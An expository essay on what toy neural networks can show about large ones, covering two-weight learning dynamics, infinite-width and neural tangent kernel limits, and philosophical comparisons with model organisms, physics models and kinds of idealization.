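# Toy models in deep learning: what simplified networks can and cannot show about large ones

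## What is a toy model of a neural network?

A toy model of a neural network is a simple setting that researchers study to understand a larger, more realistic network. They may simplify the network, the data it learns from, or both. Toy models are attractive because they can be far smaller than real networks, with as few as two adjustable numbers. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe modern systems with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, trained on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and consider a theory that follows each of those numbers "all but hopeless".

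### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns other numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a simple curved function. The next layer then does the same with the previous layer's outputs. The weights, also called parameters, are adjustable. They start out random and usually small, so the network's outputs are useless at first.

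Training adjusts the network's weights using training data, which are examples with known right answers. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent. Theorists often replace the small steps with smooth motion in continuous time because the resulting equations are easier to solve. Researchers also hold back some examples as test data. A network with a low loss on the training data and a high loss on the test data has memorized its examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

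Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can write down the architecture, data, loss and learning rule of a neural network, and can record every weight at every step of training. But they don't understand how so many interacting parts produce the result, so they study networks with fewer parts.

### What makes it a toy

Philosophers of science call what a model represents its target system (*Models in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Here the target is the large or realistic network. A phenomenon is an observable pattern that needs explaining, such as a sudden rise in test accuracy. A mechanism is the parts and processes that produce that pattern in a given system. A wind-up clock and a quartz clock show the same phenomenon, a minute hand that goes round once an hour and an hour hand that goes round twice a day, but they have different mechanisms.

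Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, say that toy models have three features. They rely on strong idealizations (assumptions known to be false of the system being modeled), include very few of the causes at work, and refer to a phenomenon in the world. One of their examples is a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet, in which Newton's laws yield a roughly elliptical orbit. In their view, there is no sharp line between toy models and other models, because simplicity and idealization both come in degrees.

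In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026), Ziming Liu, an AI researcher trained in physics, compares modeling in the two fields. In physics, nature supplies the data and researchers can simplify only the model. In AI, they can design the data as well. Liu therefore splits the word "model" into network plus data, each of which can be simple or complex, giving four combinations.

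**Simple network, simple data.** Liu's example is *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025). Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers trained a network on sequences of random vectors in which only the last vector matters for the answer, so the network has to learn both which vector to use and how to get the answer from it. They simplified the attention layer until two variables described the whole course of training. The loss barely changes for a while and then drops sharply. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the time before the drop is proportional to the sequence length and to the square root of the vectors' dimension.

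A toy model can pair a realistic network with simple data, so that the researcher controls exactly what there is to learn. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests the kinds of network that real language models use on five invented tasks. In one, the network sees the links of a chain in shuffled order and must name the item several links past a given one, without writing down the steps in between. Another is arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23.

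**Simple network, complex data.** Liu's example is *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), which aimed to recover formulas from tables of numbers. Udrescu and Tegmark fitted a plain network to each table, then used it to look for structure in the formula. For example, if adding the same amount to two inputs leaves the output unchanged, the formula depends on those inputs only through their difference, so the problem has one fewer variable. The method found all 100 equations that they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier software found 71. The example fits the category awkwardly because they generated the tables from known equations. The network is also a tool for learning about the data, not a stand-in for a larger network.

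**Complex network, complex data.** This is mainstream AI, such as a large language model trained on text from the internet. Liu calls every other combination a toy model.

That definition is useful but a bit too broad. It would include a small network that sorts photos on a phone, even though nobody built that network to learn about something else. The definition has to include the purpose, as it does for Reutlinger and colleagues, who treat a toy model as a simplified setting that someone studies to understand a target. Liu treats simplicity as a matter of degree and recommends moving between toy and target in small steps.

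### Benchmarks and scaled-down copies

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for scoring and comparing systems, can look like a toy model. It can show that one network does better than another without explaining why, and a network that scores well can still have a surprising weakness. In Part 4.2 of his series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained several networks whose design needs less computation than the standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They matched or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks, yet could not reliably pick a birth year out of a 500-token passage. Whether a task is a benchmark or a toy depends on how it is used, and the same task can be both. Allen-Zhu, for example, also calls his invented tasks "synthetic benchmarks."

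A toy model of a neural network changes what the network learns, or how it works, to isolate one thing. It differs more from a production system than a scaled-down copy does, since the copy keeps the same design and kind of data but uses a smaller network and less data. A scaled-down copy is like a model ship in a towing tank, and even the model ship's results can't simply be multiplied to predict those of the full-sized ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ship need not meet a hundred times the water resistance of its 1:100 model.

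In Allen-Zhu's experiments, small networks trained on invented tasks were a better guide to large networks than a scaled-down copy was, even though the copy was closer to the original. He was testing Canon layers, a small addition to the network that passes information directly between neighbouring tokens. The benefit was clear on the invented tasks, in networks of under 100 million parameters. It was mostly undetectable in a typical academic copy, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, because chance differences between runs could move a score by 2 to 4 percent. He then trained 16 Transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens, half of them with Canon layers. In all four combinations of size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks.

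So the toy model made a correct prediction where the copy had shown almost nothing. But this evidence comes from one researcher testing his own idea on his own tasks, and the large runs mainly confirm that the addition helps. It is harder to establish whether it helps for the reason the small tasks suggested.

### A network with two weights

The gap between getting the behaviour right and getting the reason right is easiest to see in a toy small enough to solve by hand. Take a network with one input x and two weights, one after the other, so that its output is w₂w₁x. There is no curved function in between. The right answer for every input is sx, where s is a fixed number, the target slope. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

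½(s − w₁w₂)²

A single weight equal to s would do the job just as well, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. It does change how the network learns. Under gradient descent in continuous time, the weights move according to

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)  and  dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

The bracket is the remaining error. The *other* weight multiplies it, so each weight scales how fast the other changes. While both are tiny, both change slowly. As one grows, the other speeds up, which in turn speeds up the first. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback.

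Suppose the two weights start out equal and positive. They then stay equal, and their product u = w₁w₂, which is the slope the network has learned so far, obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow when u is near zero, slow again when u is near s, and fastest halfway. With s = 1 and a starting value u₀ = 0.001, the slope grows 250 times faster at the halfway point than at the start. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

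u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

and it reaches half its target at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

For u₀ = 0.001, this gives about 1.33 when s = 3 and about 3.45 when s = 1. In a program with a step size of 0.01, that would be around steps 133 and 345. The wait depends on both s and the starting weights, which the researcher chooses.

The next model has two such pairs of weights side by side, each with its own input. One pair has a target slope of 3 and the other has a target slope of 1. As long as the inputs are uncorrelated, the pairs do not affect each other. The table shows the share of its target that each pair has reached, and the last column shows the share for a network with a single weight that starts from zero.

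| Time | Strong pair (s = 3) | Weak pair (s = 1) | Single weight (any s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | over 99% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

The single weight improves fastest at the start, and on the same schedule whatever its target. The paired weights change little at first and then rise, and the strong component is nearly finished before the weak one has properly begun. Someone who watched only the weak component would see little change for a long time and then what looks like a sudden new ability, even though the equation is the same throughout.

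This is the smallest case of a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied networks with many weights in each layer and no curved functions. They showed that training splits into independent components if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitable, and that each component follows the equation for u above. A component is a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs, and s measures how strongly the two go together. They also trained a network with curved functions on 32 inputs whose features came from a branching family tree. Its learning curves were close to the formula, though they wrote that the match was "likely to be problem dependent".

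### From two weights to billions

Curves of this kind also appear in large networks. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than a hundred training runs of language models with up to 6 billion parameters. The average loss falls smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stays flat, drops over a short interval and goes flat again. An S-curve from the same family as the one above fits these drops well.

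The S-shape alone does not show that the two-weight network explains these curves, because almost anything that grows in proportion to its current size and then runs out of room follows an S-curve, including a rumour spreading through a school. Wang and colleagues use the curve to find out when each token is learned, and say that they do not mean "to claim exact logistic dynamics". They also cite earlier work suggesting a different explanation, that some tokens are learned later because predicting them depends on having learned something else first. The two-weight network has no such dependence. Its weak component is learned late because that component's own weights are small, and it would be learned just as late without the strong component.

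The experiments of Zucchet and colleagues fall somewhere in between. In their attention toy, better weights improve the attention and better attention improves the weights. Zucchet and colleagues compare this feedback to the feedback in networks like those of Saxe and colleagues. When they moved to a small but standard two-layer Transformer, the plateau and the sharp drop remained, but the formula for the length of the plateau no longer held. The length grew with roughly the 0.5 power of the size of the vectors in the toy, and with the 1.29 power in the Transformer. This was only a modest step towards realism, so it remains open how much of the general behaviour would persist after a large one.

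Researchers disagree about how much this shows about large networks. Nam and colleagues think that feedback between layers accounts for a range of behaviour in large networks, and they want theorists to explore that idea fully before studying the curved functions. Liu reports the standard objection that even when a toy and a real network do the same thing, it may be "for entirely different reasons". Both sides can accept the algebra above, which explains why the weak component is learned late in a network with a handful of weights but doesn't establish that a network with hundreds of billions of weights would behave the same way for the same reason.

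## How far do the comparisons with laboratory animals and physics models hold?

Biologists learn about people by studying flies and mice, and physicists learn about magnets by studying grids of arrows. Researchers who work on toy models of neural networks often cite these successes. A 2026 essay on interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, compares small networks to Gregor Mendel's peas and Judah Folkman's mice. Mendel could isolate the traits of his peas, cross the plants and count the results, which revealed a pattern of heredity. Folkman discovered drugs that cured cancer in mice. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, he replied that if you were a mouse with cancer, he could probably cure you. The essay likewise claims only that researchers can probably understand small networks trained on logical formulas.

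The author accepts that some mechanisms may exist only in large networks. In this view, researchers first learn how to understand networks by studying small ones, then ask which principles hold at scale. This is a good reason to study small networks, but it doesn't show that the findings are likely to hold in large ones. Drugs that work on Folkman's principle now treat millions of people, yet many other treatments that succeed in mice fail in people. To judge the comparison, we need to know why results in mice would carry over to people, and whether a similar reason applies to networks.

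### Why a fruit fly can stand in for other animals

Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish model organisms from the other species that biologists experiment on. A biologist may study a turtle's shell only to learn about turtles. A model organism, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, is a species that a whole community studies in depth, hoping the results will apply widely, especially to humans. Ankeny and Leonelli also distinguish the phenomenon under study from the scope of the result, the range of organisms to which the result should apply. When biologists used frogs to study breathing, for example, the scope was mammals.

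Their account can be laid out as an argument with three premises:

1. The fruit fly and the other animal have a common ancestor, and evolution has kept the process in question much the same in both.
2. Laboratories work on standard strains, bred to vary as little as possible, so a result from one laboratory applies to the flies in another.
3. Laboratories share flies, data and methods through stock centres and public databases, so knowledge of the whole animal builds up.

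The conclusion is that a finding about a basic process in the fly will probably hold in the other animal.

Only the first premise connects the fly to anything else. The other two make biologists surer of what they know about flies, which helps indirectly because people who know the fly well can more easily notice where it is unusual. Machine learning has rough equivalents of these two premises, including public code and shared test sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers sometimes call the fruit fly of the field. But standardisation can make a model less representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), some medical researchers now deliberately expose laboratory mice to microbes again, because results from overly controlled experiments may not carry over to patients.

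The first premise has weak spots even in biology. Ankeny and Leonelli point out that the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans* are highly specialised, and that their genes often differ a great deal from the matching genes in mammals. Biologists chose these animals partly because they are cheap to keep and quick to breed, and only later found out how much evolution had conserved. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term for "model organisms of misalignment", models they deliberately train to have an undesirable trait, but using the name doesn't show that the first premise holds for these models.

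### Is a small network a specimen or a construction?

Philosophers disagree about whether a fruit fly is a model in the same sense as a set of equations. Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that it isn't, because scientists draw conclusions from the two in different ways.

Their example of a theoretical model comes from fishing. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped, and afterwards predators made up a larger share of the fish. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, in which V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

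dV/dt = rV − aVP  and  dP/dt = baVP − mP

In Volterra's model, prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. The number a sets how often predators catch prey, and b sets how many new predators result from each catch. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of m/(ab) for the prey and r/a for the predators. If fishing removes both at the same rate f, r falls to r − f and m rises to m + f, so the average number of prey goes up and the average number of predators goes down. When fishing stops, the reverse happens, as it did in the Adriatic. Because Volterra had chosen every term himself, he knew that the result came from each population's growth depending on the other's size, and he could ask whether real fish shared that feature.

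The first laboratory fruit flies came from windowsills and backyards rather than being designed from scratch, and biologists treat them as specimens of a larger class. Levy and Currie describe two kinds of evidence that justify extrapolating from a specimen. One is shared ancestry. Biologists have never measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, so they estimated it from smaller squid in the same family. The estimate suggests that the animal needs too little food to be a fast hunter and probably waits for its prey. The other kind is circumstantial. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve signal travels by studying the giant nerve fibre of a common squid. They suggested that the mechanism might be the same in other organisms, because changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in tissue from many of them, including frogs and crustaceans.

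The network with two weights is clearly a construction like Volterra's. A small language model trained on ordinary text is closer to a specimen, because nobody chose its weights and researchers have to find out what it learned. Many toy models fall in between. When researchers train a small Transformer on an invented task, gradient descent sets the weights, but the researchers decide everything there is to learn.

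Levy and Currie discuss biological experiments that are mixed in the same way. In one, Ratcliff and colleagues put yeast under conditions that favoured larger size until it formed clumps of many cells. They wanted to know how multicellular life could begin, and had no special interest in yeast. The yeast was alive but served as a constructed analogue, and critics objected that peculiarities of yeast had affected the result. This experiment seems the best comparison for a small network trained on an invented task. Such a network can surprise its builders, but the surprise may come from a peculiarity of the task.

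The Stanford Encyclopedia entry is sceptical about using neural networks in place of animals or people, partly because networks share no evolutionary history with them. Using a small network in place of a large one is easier to justify, since both are trained networks, but that is a very broad class. Levy and Currie stress that membership of a class doesn't by itself justify generalizing to the other members. Researchers also need evidence that the class is uniform in the respect they care about.

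### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists who try to collect that evidence face a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Scientists use a model because they can learn only so much from the target directly. But to know that the model resembles the target in the ways that matter, they seem to need knowledge of the target that would make the model unnecessary.

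Steel argues that researchers can trace the steps from cause to effect in the model, then compare the model with its target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. Sometimes comparing a single late stage is enough, because any important difference earlier would have to show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them have a higher risk of cancer, but that alone doesn't prove the poison is the cause, and a trial would be unethical. Rats and mice are equally close relatives of ours, so ancestry can't show which of them people resemble here. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers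 also found the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without following the whole path from poison to tumour in a person.

The circle is less of a problem for neural networks. Researchers with access to a large network can inspect it directly, and can change a setting and retrain it if they can afford to. This allows a more modest use of toy models. Levy and Currie note that biologists often find a stretch of DNA in one species and then look for it directly in another. They use the first species to decide what to look for, without assuming that the second is the same. Researchers can use a toy model in the same way to decide what to look for in a large network, and a wrong guess wastes only the time spent checking it.

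It is harder to know which stages to compare. Researchers studying aflatoxin already knew that the way a body processes a substance often determines whether it causes cancer. There is no agreed list of the stages that matter in networks, and researchers learn little from some obvious comparisons, such as whether both learning curves are S-shaped.

Changing the starting weights would be a better test. In the two-weight network, making the starting slope u₀ ten times smaller delays learning by about 1.15/s, where s is the target slope. A researcher who suspected the same mechanism in a larger network could retrain it from smaller weights and check whether the delay grew in a similar way. If it didn't, that would count against the explanation, even if the S-curves matched well.

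Trott thinks Steel describes what biologists do when they extrapolate well, but he is less sure the method works where mechanisms are harder to define, as in the social sciences. He also suspects that many extrapolations in both fields are premature. Neural networks are easier to measure than societies, but researchers often have no better idea of what the relevant stages of a mechanism are.

### Why a grid of arrows can explain a magnet

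The argument from physics needs neither common ancestry nor a match between the parts. The Ising model is a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to line up, and heat disturbs them. A real magnet is much more complicated, yet the model is accurate near the critical point, the temperature T_c at which the magnet loses its magnetism. Just below it, the magnetism shrinks in proportion to

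(T_c − T)^β

where T is the temperature and β is about 0.33 in the three-dimensional Ising model. Experimenters find almost the same exponent in some real magnets. They also find it in fluids, for the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour near the fluid's own critical point.

Physicists explain the agreement with a technique called renormalization, in which they describe a system at coarser and coarser scales and see which details still matter. The simplest example is a single row of arrows. Let K be the strength of the pull between neighbours divided by the temperature. If we average over the possible states of every second arrow, the remaining arrows form another row of the same kind, with a new strength K′ that satisfies

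tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, tanh K falls from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01 in four steps. Any other finite K also shrinks towards zero, so at any temperature above absolute zero every such row looks disordered from far enough away, and the starting value of K affects only how far that is.

In two or three dimensions there is also a critical value of K, at which the system looks statistically the same at every large scale. At their critical values, systems with very different parts can approach the same large-scale description, and physicists say they belong to the same universality class. The technique also identifies the details that do matter. One is the number of dimensions, which affects β (exactly 1/8 for a flat grid).

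*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) builds on *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), which Rice wrote with Robert Batterman. One of its examples is a model of a fluid in which particles hop along a hexagonal grid in six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide. Real fluids don't work this way, but over many particles and steps the model reproduces much of their large-scale behaviour. Batterman and Rice argue that such a model can explain a real fluid without representing its parts accurately, as long as a separate demonstration shows that most of the differences between the two are irrelevant.

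In a 2015 reply, the philosopher Marc Lange objected that their account doesn't show why the model explains the fluid and not the other way round, since both are in the same universality class. He also argued that their view may amount to the ordinary one they reject, on which a model explains through features it shares with its target. Membership of the same universality class looks like such a feature. This second objection seems strong, but it changes little for someone deciding whether to trust a toy model, because on either view somebody has to show that the differences between the model and its target don't matter.

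Rice also uses "universality" more loosely, for cases where nobody has done a calculation like the one above. Climate researchers measured the area and perimeter of a great many ponds on melting Arctic ice and found that the ponds change from simple to convoluted shapes at an area of about 100 square metres, much as a material changes phase. Rice argues that this discovery justified borrowing mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. He also allows a universality class to contain only one model and one real system.

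If a universality class has only two members and there is no independent argument that their details are irrelevant, the label adds little to the observation that the two behave alike. Most evidence of universality in deep learning consists of similarities that researchers have measured but haven't derived.

### What could do the same job for neural networks?

All networks trained by gradient descent follow the same basic rule, one of what Simon and colleagues call the "equations of motion" of deep learning. But systems with the same equations can behave very differently. Under Newton's laws, for example, adding a third body to a two-body system can make its motion chaotic.

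Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that gives a closer example, using neural networks. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three, and the only difference between runs is the number that multiplies the larger network's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weights grow a lot and line up with those of the smaller one, which is called rich training. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move even though the loss falls, which is called lazy training. Both runs use the same architecture and learning rule, so sharing these doesn't guarantee that a toy network and a large one learn in the same way.

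A toy Transformer and a production language model both contain attention layers, much as flies and people have related genes. These shared parts may be another reason to expect findings to carry over, but they don't guarantee it. Related genes can do different jobs, and the formula that Zucchet and colleagues derived for their simplified attention layer failed even in a small standard Transformer.

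Networks may not need shared parts to behave alike. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that Transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for images, do about equally well on vision tasks when they have the same amount of data and computation and are trained in similar ways. In image generation, two different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. These results are encouraging for theory in general, but they suggest that similarities between networks often come from something other than their parts.

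The closest parallel to the physicists' argument is the study of very large networks, in which theorists let the width (the number of units in each layer) go to infinity, as physicists do with the number of particles. Simon and colleagues describe a common belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

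There is also more than one kind of infinitely wide network. The network is lazy if the starting weights in its last layer shrink as one over the square root of the width, but it can be rich if they shrink as one over the width. Infinitely deep networks also come in different versions, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which is more important.

Still, this approach has had a practical success. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and its best value normally falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best value stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a narrow network with less computation and use the result in a wide one. The theory lets them correct in advance for a difference between the small system and the large one, which is also what makes renormalization so useful. But it relates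 only networks that share a design and differ in size, so it doesn't connect a Transformer trained on arithmetic to one trained on the internet. Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

The last candidate is the way networks represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a pattern of numbers, and researchers can compare which inputs get similar patterns in different networks. Simon and colleagues review many findings that these representations are alike across random starting weights, designs and training sets, and even between image and text networks. They leave open how general and how strong the similarity is, and cite work from 2026 showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

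Even if the convergence is real, it gives limited support to toy models, because networks become more similar as they get larger and perform better. Small networks may therefore be poor guides to large ones even if large ones are good guides to one another.

Simon and colleagues compare this convergence to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. This argument differs from the one about fruit flies because it relies on a shared problem rather than a shared ancestor. For networks, the problem comes largely from the data. Natural images and sounds have statistical patterns in common, and in many languages a few words are very frequent while most are rare. Simon and colleagues think such structure may be the ultimate source of similar representations. If so, researchers who replace real data with random vectors may remove what makes large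 networks resemble one another. They can avoid this by simplifying the network instead and training it on real text.

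## What kinds of simplification do theorists make, and what justifies each?

Most toy models rest on several false assumptions, and theorists can have a different reason for each. The network with two weights has no nonlinear activation functions, starts with equal weights and learns in continuous time. Real networks differ on all these points, but how much each difference matters depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

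### Weisberg's three kinds

The philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted such assumptions into three kinds in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). In a later review, *Idealization* (2014), Alkistis Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue that idealization is not a single concept and that each kind has its own justification. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, explain the three kinds as follows.

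Galilean idealization distorts a theory to make it computationally tractable. Galileo, for example, wanted to know how bodies fall in a vacuum. He didn't have one, so he studied the case with the least resistance he could find and assumed that it was close enough. The justification is practical and temporary, because scientists ultimately want a completely accurate description and should remove the distortion once better mathematics or computers allow it. Replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one is called de-idealization.

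Minimalist idealization keeps "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon". A factor is core if it affects whether the phenomenon occurs or its essential character. Weisberg's example is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Theorists explaining the law often assume that the molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but at low pressure, including the collisions would not change the prediction. Theorists don't plan to add the collisions back later, because they leave them out as irrelevant. The simpler model explains better because it contains only what matters.

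Multiple-models idealization means building several related but incompatible models without expecting to find a single best one. Scientists want models to have different qualities, such as precision and generality, and improving one often weakens another. The US National Weather Service uses three models that make conflicting false assumptions because it has found that this produces the most accurate forecasts.

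The kind of idealization determines what a critic can reasonably ask for. A theorist who makes a Galilean idealization should offer some prospect of correcting it, while one who makes a minimalist idealization should offer evidence now that the missing factor makes no difference.

### One assumption can change kind

In the two-weight network, continuous time is a Galilean idealization, since it makes the equation solvable and anyone can restore the discrete steps by running the program. Small steps hardly change the S-shaped curve, but large ones can keep the weights from settling. Close to the solution, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 2ηs, where s is the target slope, so the error grows from step to step if η is larger than 1/s.

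Something similar happens in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues describe how the loss surface typically becomes more sharply curved during training, until its curvature hovers around the level at which the chosen step size would become unstable. The smooth equations leave this out, but theorists have since largely corrected this Galilean simplification by adding a penalty for curvature. The corrected equations closely follow the training of realistic networks under several methods, at least when every step uses all the training data.

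The missing curved functions are harder to classify, because the same equations can be used to explain different things. A theorist who leaves the functions out because they make no difference to the plateau and the sudden drop is making a minimalist idealization. Saxe and colleagues found S-curves in a network with curved functions, which is some evidence that they make no difference there. A theorist who wants to explain how a network tells cats from dogs can't defend the omission this way, because a network without curved functions can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. For that purpose, the omission is Galilean at best.

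### Infinite width and the neural tangent kernel

The most influential simplification in the theory of deep learning is probably infinite width. To see what it does, take n pairs of weights that all read the same input and add up to one output:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)x / √n

The weights start out random, with a typical size of 1. Dividing by √n keeps the starting output from growing with the width.

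Now let θ stand for all the weights of a network and θ₀ for their starting values. If the weights move only a little during training, we can expand the network to first order around its start:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here each entry of ∇f is the rate at which the output changes as one weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input x. Training it is therefore ordinary linear regression, with the entries of ∇f as fixed features of the input.

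When gradient descent corrects the network's output on one input x′, the output on another input x changes too, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This function is the neural tangent kernel. If K is large for two photographs, training on one strongly affects the output for the other. Kernel regression, a much older method, uses a similarity measure like K to combine the training answers into a prediction for a new input.

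The approximation is useful only if the weights stay close to their starting values. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the hidden layers get wider, K approaches a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the particular random starting weights, and stays there throughout training. With a squared loss, each component of the error then shrinks as e^(−λt), at a rate λ that the kernel determines in advance. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a wide enough network of a common type, once fully trained, makes the same predictions as kernel regression.

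A network can learn even if its weights barely move, because the effects of many small changes add up. In the example above, each weight changes by an amount of order 1/√n, but there are 2n of them. Jacot and colleagues make the same point about the hidden units, whose individual changes shrink with width while their collective change remains significant.

This was a major advance, because it replaced an intractable problem with one that statisticians already understood. But it also removed the S-shaped learning curve of the two-weight network. In that network, K is w₁² + w₂², and the curve bends into an S because K grows as the weights grow. If K is fixed, every component follows an exponential curve like that of the single weight, with no plateau or sudden rise.

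### Two limits of one network

A more serious loss is that the network's representations do not change during training in the kernel theory's infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. They trained a system to represent words as lists of numbers. The lists for US cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but the cities separated from the states in a different infinite-width limit where representations do change.

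They also proved that pretraining is useless in the kernel limit when engineers replace the last layer for a new task. Even if the engineers then retrain the whole network, it does no better than one that starts from random weights. Modern language models depend on pretraining, so the kernel limit leaves out something essential about them.

The other limit comes from dividing the output by n instead of √n and multiplying the step size by n to compensate. The output now starts much closer to zero, so the weights have to move further to produce the right answer. We can solve both versions of the example above exactly. The table shows the results for a target slope of 3 and an output that starts at zero. K is the rate at which the network closes the remaining gap, and it starts at 2 in every case.

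| Output divided by | Width | Typical change in a weight | K at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| √width | 100 | 0.15 | 2.09 |
| √width | 10,000 | 0.015 | 2.0009 |
| width | 100 | 1.13 | 6.32 |
| width | 10,000 | 1.13 | 6.32 |

Widening the network makes it lazier in the top half, but in the bottom half the weights change by more than their starting size no matter how wide the network is. All four networks learn the same straight line.

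Yang and Hu studied a family of rules for how starting weights and step sizes depend on width. They set aside the rules under which training diverges or the network's function never changes. Each remaining rule leads either to a limit that learns features or to a kernel limit, but not both. The default settings in common software lead to a kernel limit once the step size is small enough to be stable. Yang and Hu point out that finite networks with those settings do learn features, which the infinite network cannot do.

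The maximal update parametrization is a rule for scaling a network with its width that lets the weights in every layer change as much as possible without diverging. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, show how much the choice of rule matters. They started with an image-classification network of width 64 and widened it under two rules that gave the same network at that width. Widening raised the test loss under the kernel scaling and lowered it under the maximal update rule. Someone who had tried only the kernel scaling might have concluded that wide networks learn worse, but Atanasov and colleagues call that effect "entirely an artifact of the parameterization".

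An infinite-width limit can be unrealistic even if it learns features. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares several parametrizations of three-layer networks. Under one of them, the integrable parametrization, the features change during training but become less diverse as the network gets wider.

The maximal update rule also underlies the method described earlier for tuning wide networks using narrow ones. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced this method as μTransfer and tested it on machine translation and language model pretraining.

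Using this limit is justified partly because networks of practical size come close to it. Atanasov and colleagues report that under the maximal update rule, the loss curves of image and language networks begin to coincide once the networks are wide enough, and even the outputs for a single test example start to agree. A proof that something holds at infinite width can't show this, because the kernel limit has equally good proofs. We also need to know which limit the proof is about and whether the networks we care about are near it.

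Theorists also send quantities other than width to infinity, and the order can matter. Simon and colleagues note that if a network's size goes to infinity while its dataset stays fixed, the network can fit the training data perfectly, and the theory no longer describes how performance improves with model size. To study that improvement, theorists may have to let size and data grow together at a fixed ratio.

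Simon and colleagues, however, cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a language model for a particular purpose, keeps the network close to its first-order approximation. A theorist could therefore defend a fixed kernel as a minimalist idealization of fine-tuning, but not of pretraining.

### Models that contradict each other

Deep linear networks, which are larger versions of the two-weight network, keep the nonlinear dependence on the weights that the first-order approximation removes. They reproduce the plateaus and staged learning described earlier, but their output is linear in the data, so they can't show how a network learns a curved function. Kernel regression can, because the first-order approximation can still be nonlinear in the data. It also lets theorists predict a network's test performance from its architecture and the structure of its data, but it can't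 describe features that change, and it tends to overestimate how many examples a network needs.

We can't combine the two into a complete theory, because one requires the kernel to change during training and the other requires it to stay fixed. This looks like Weisberg's multiple-models idealization, with each model serving its own purpose. But while the weather service can check its combination of models against tomorrow's weather, a theorist with two incompatible models of learning can too easily use whichever one fits after seeing the result. It would be more convincing to say in advance when each should apply, for example by measuring how much K changes early in training.

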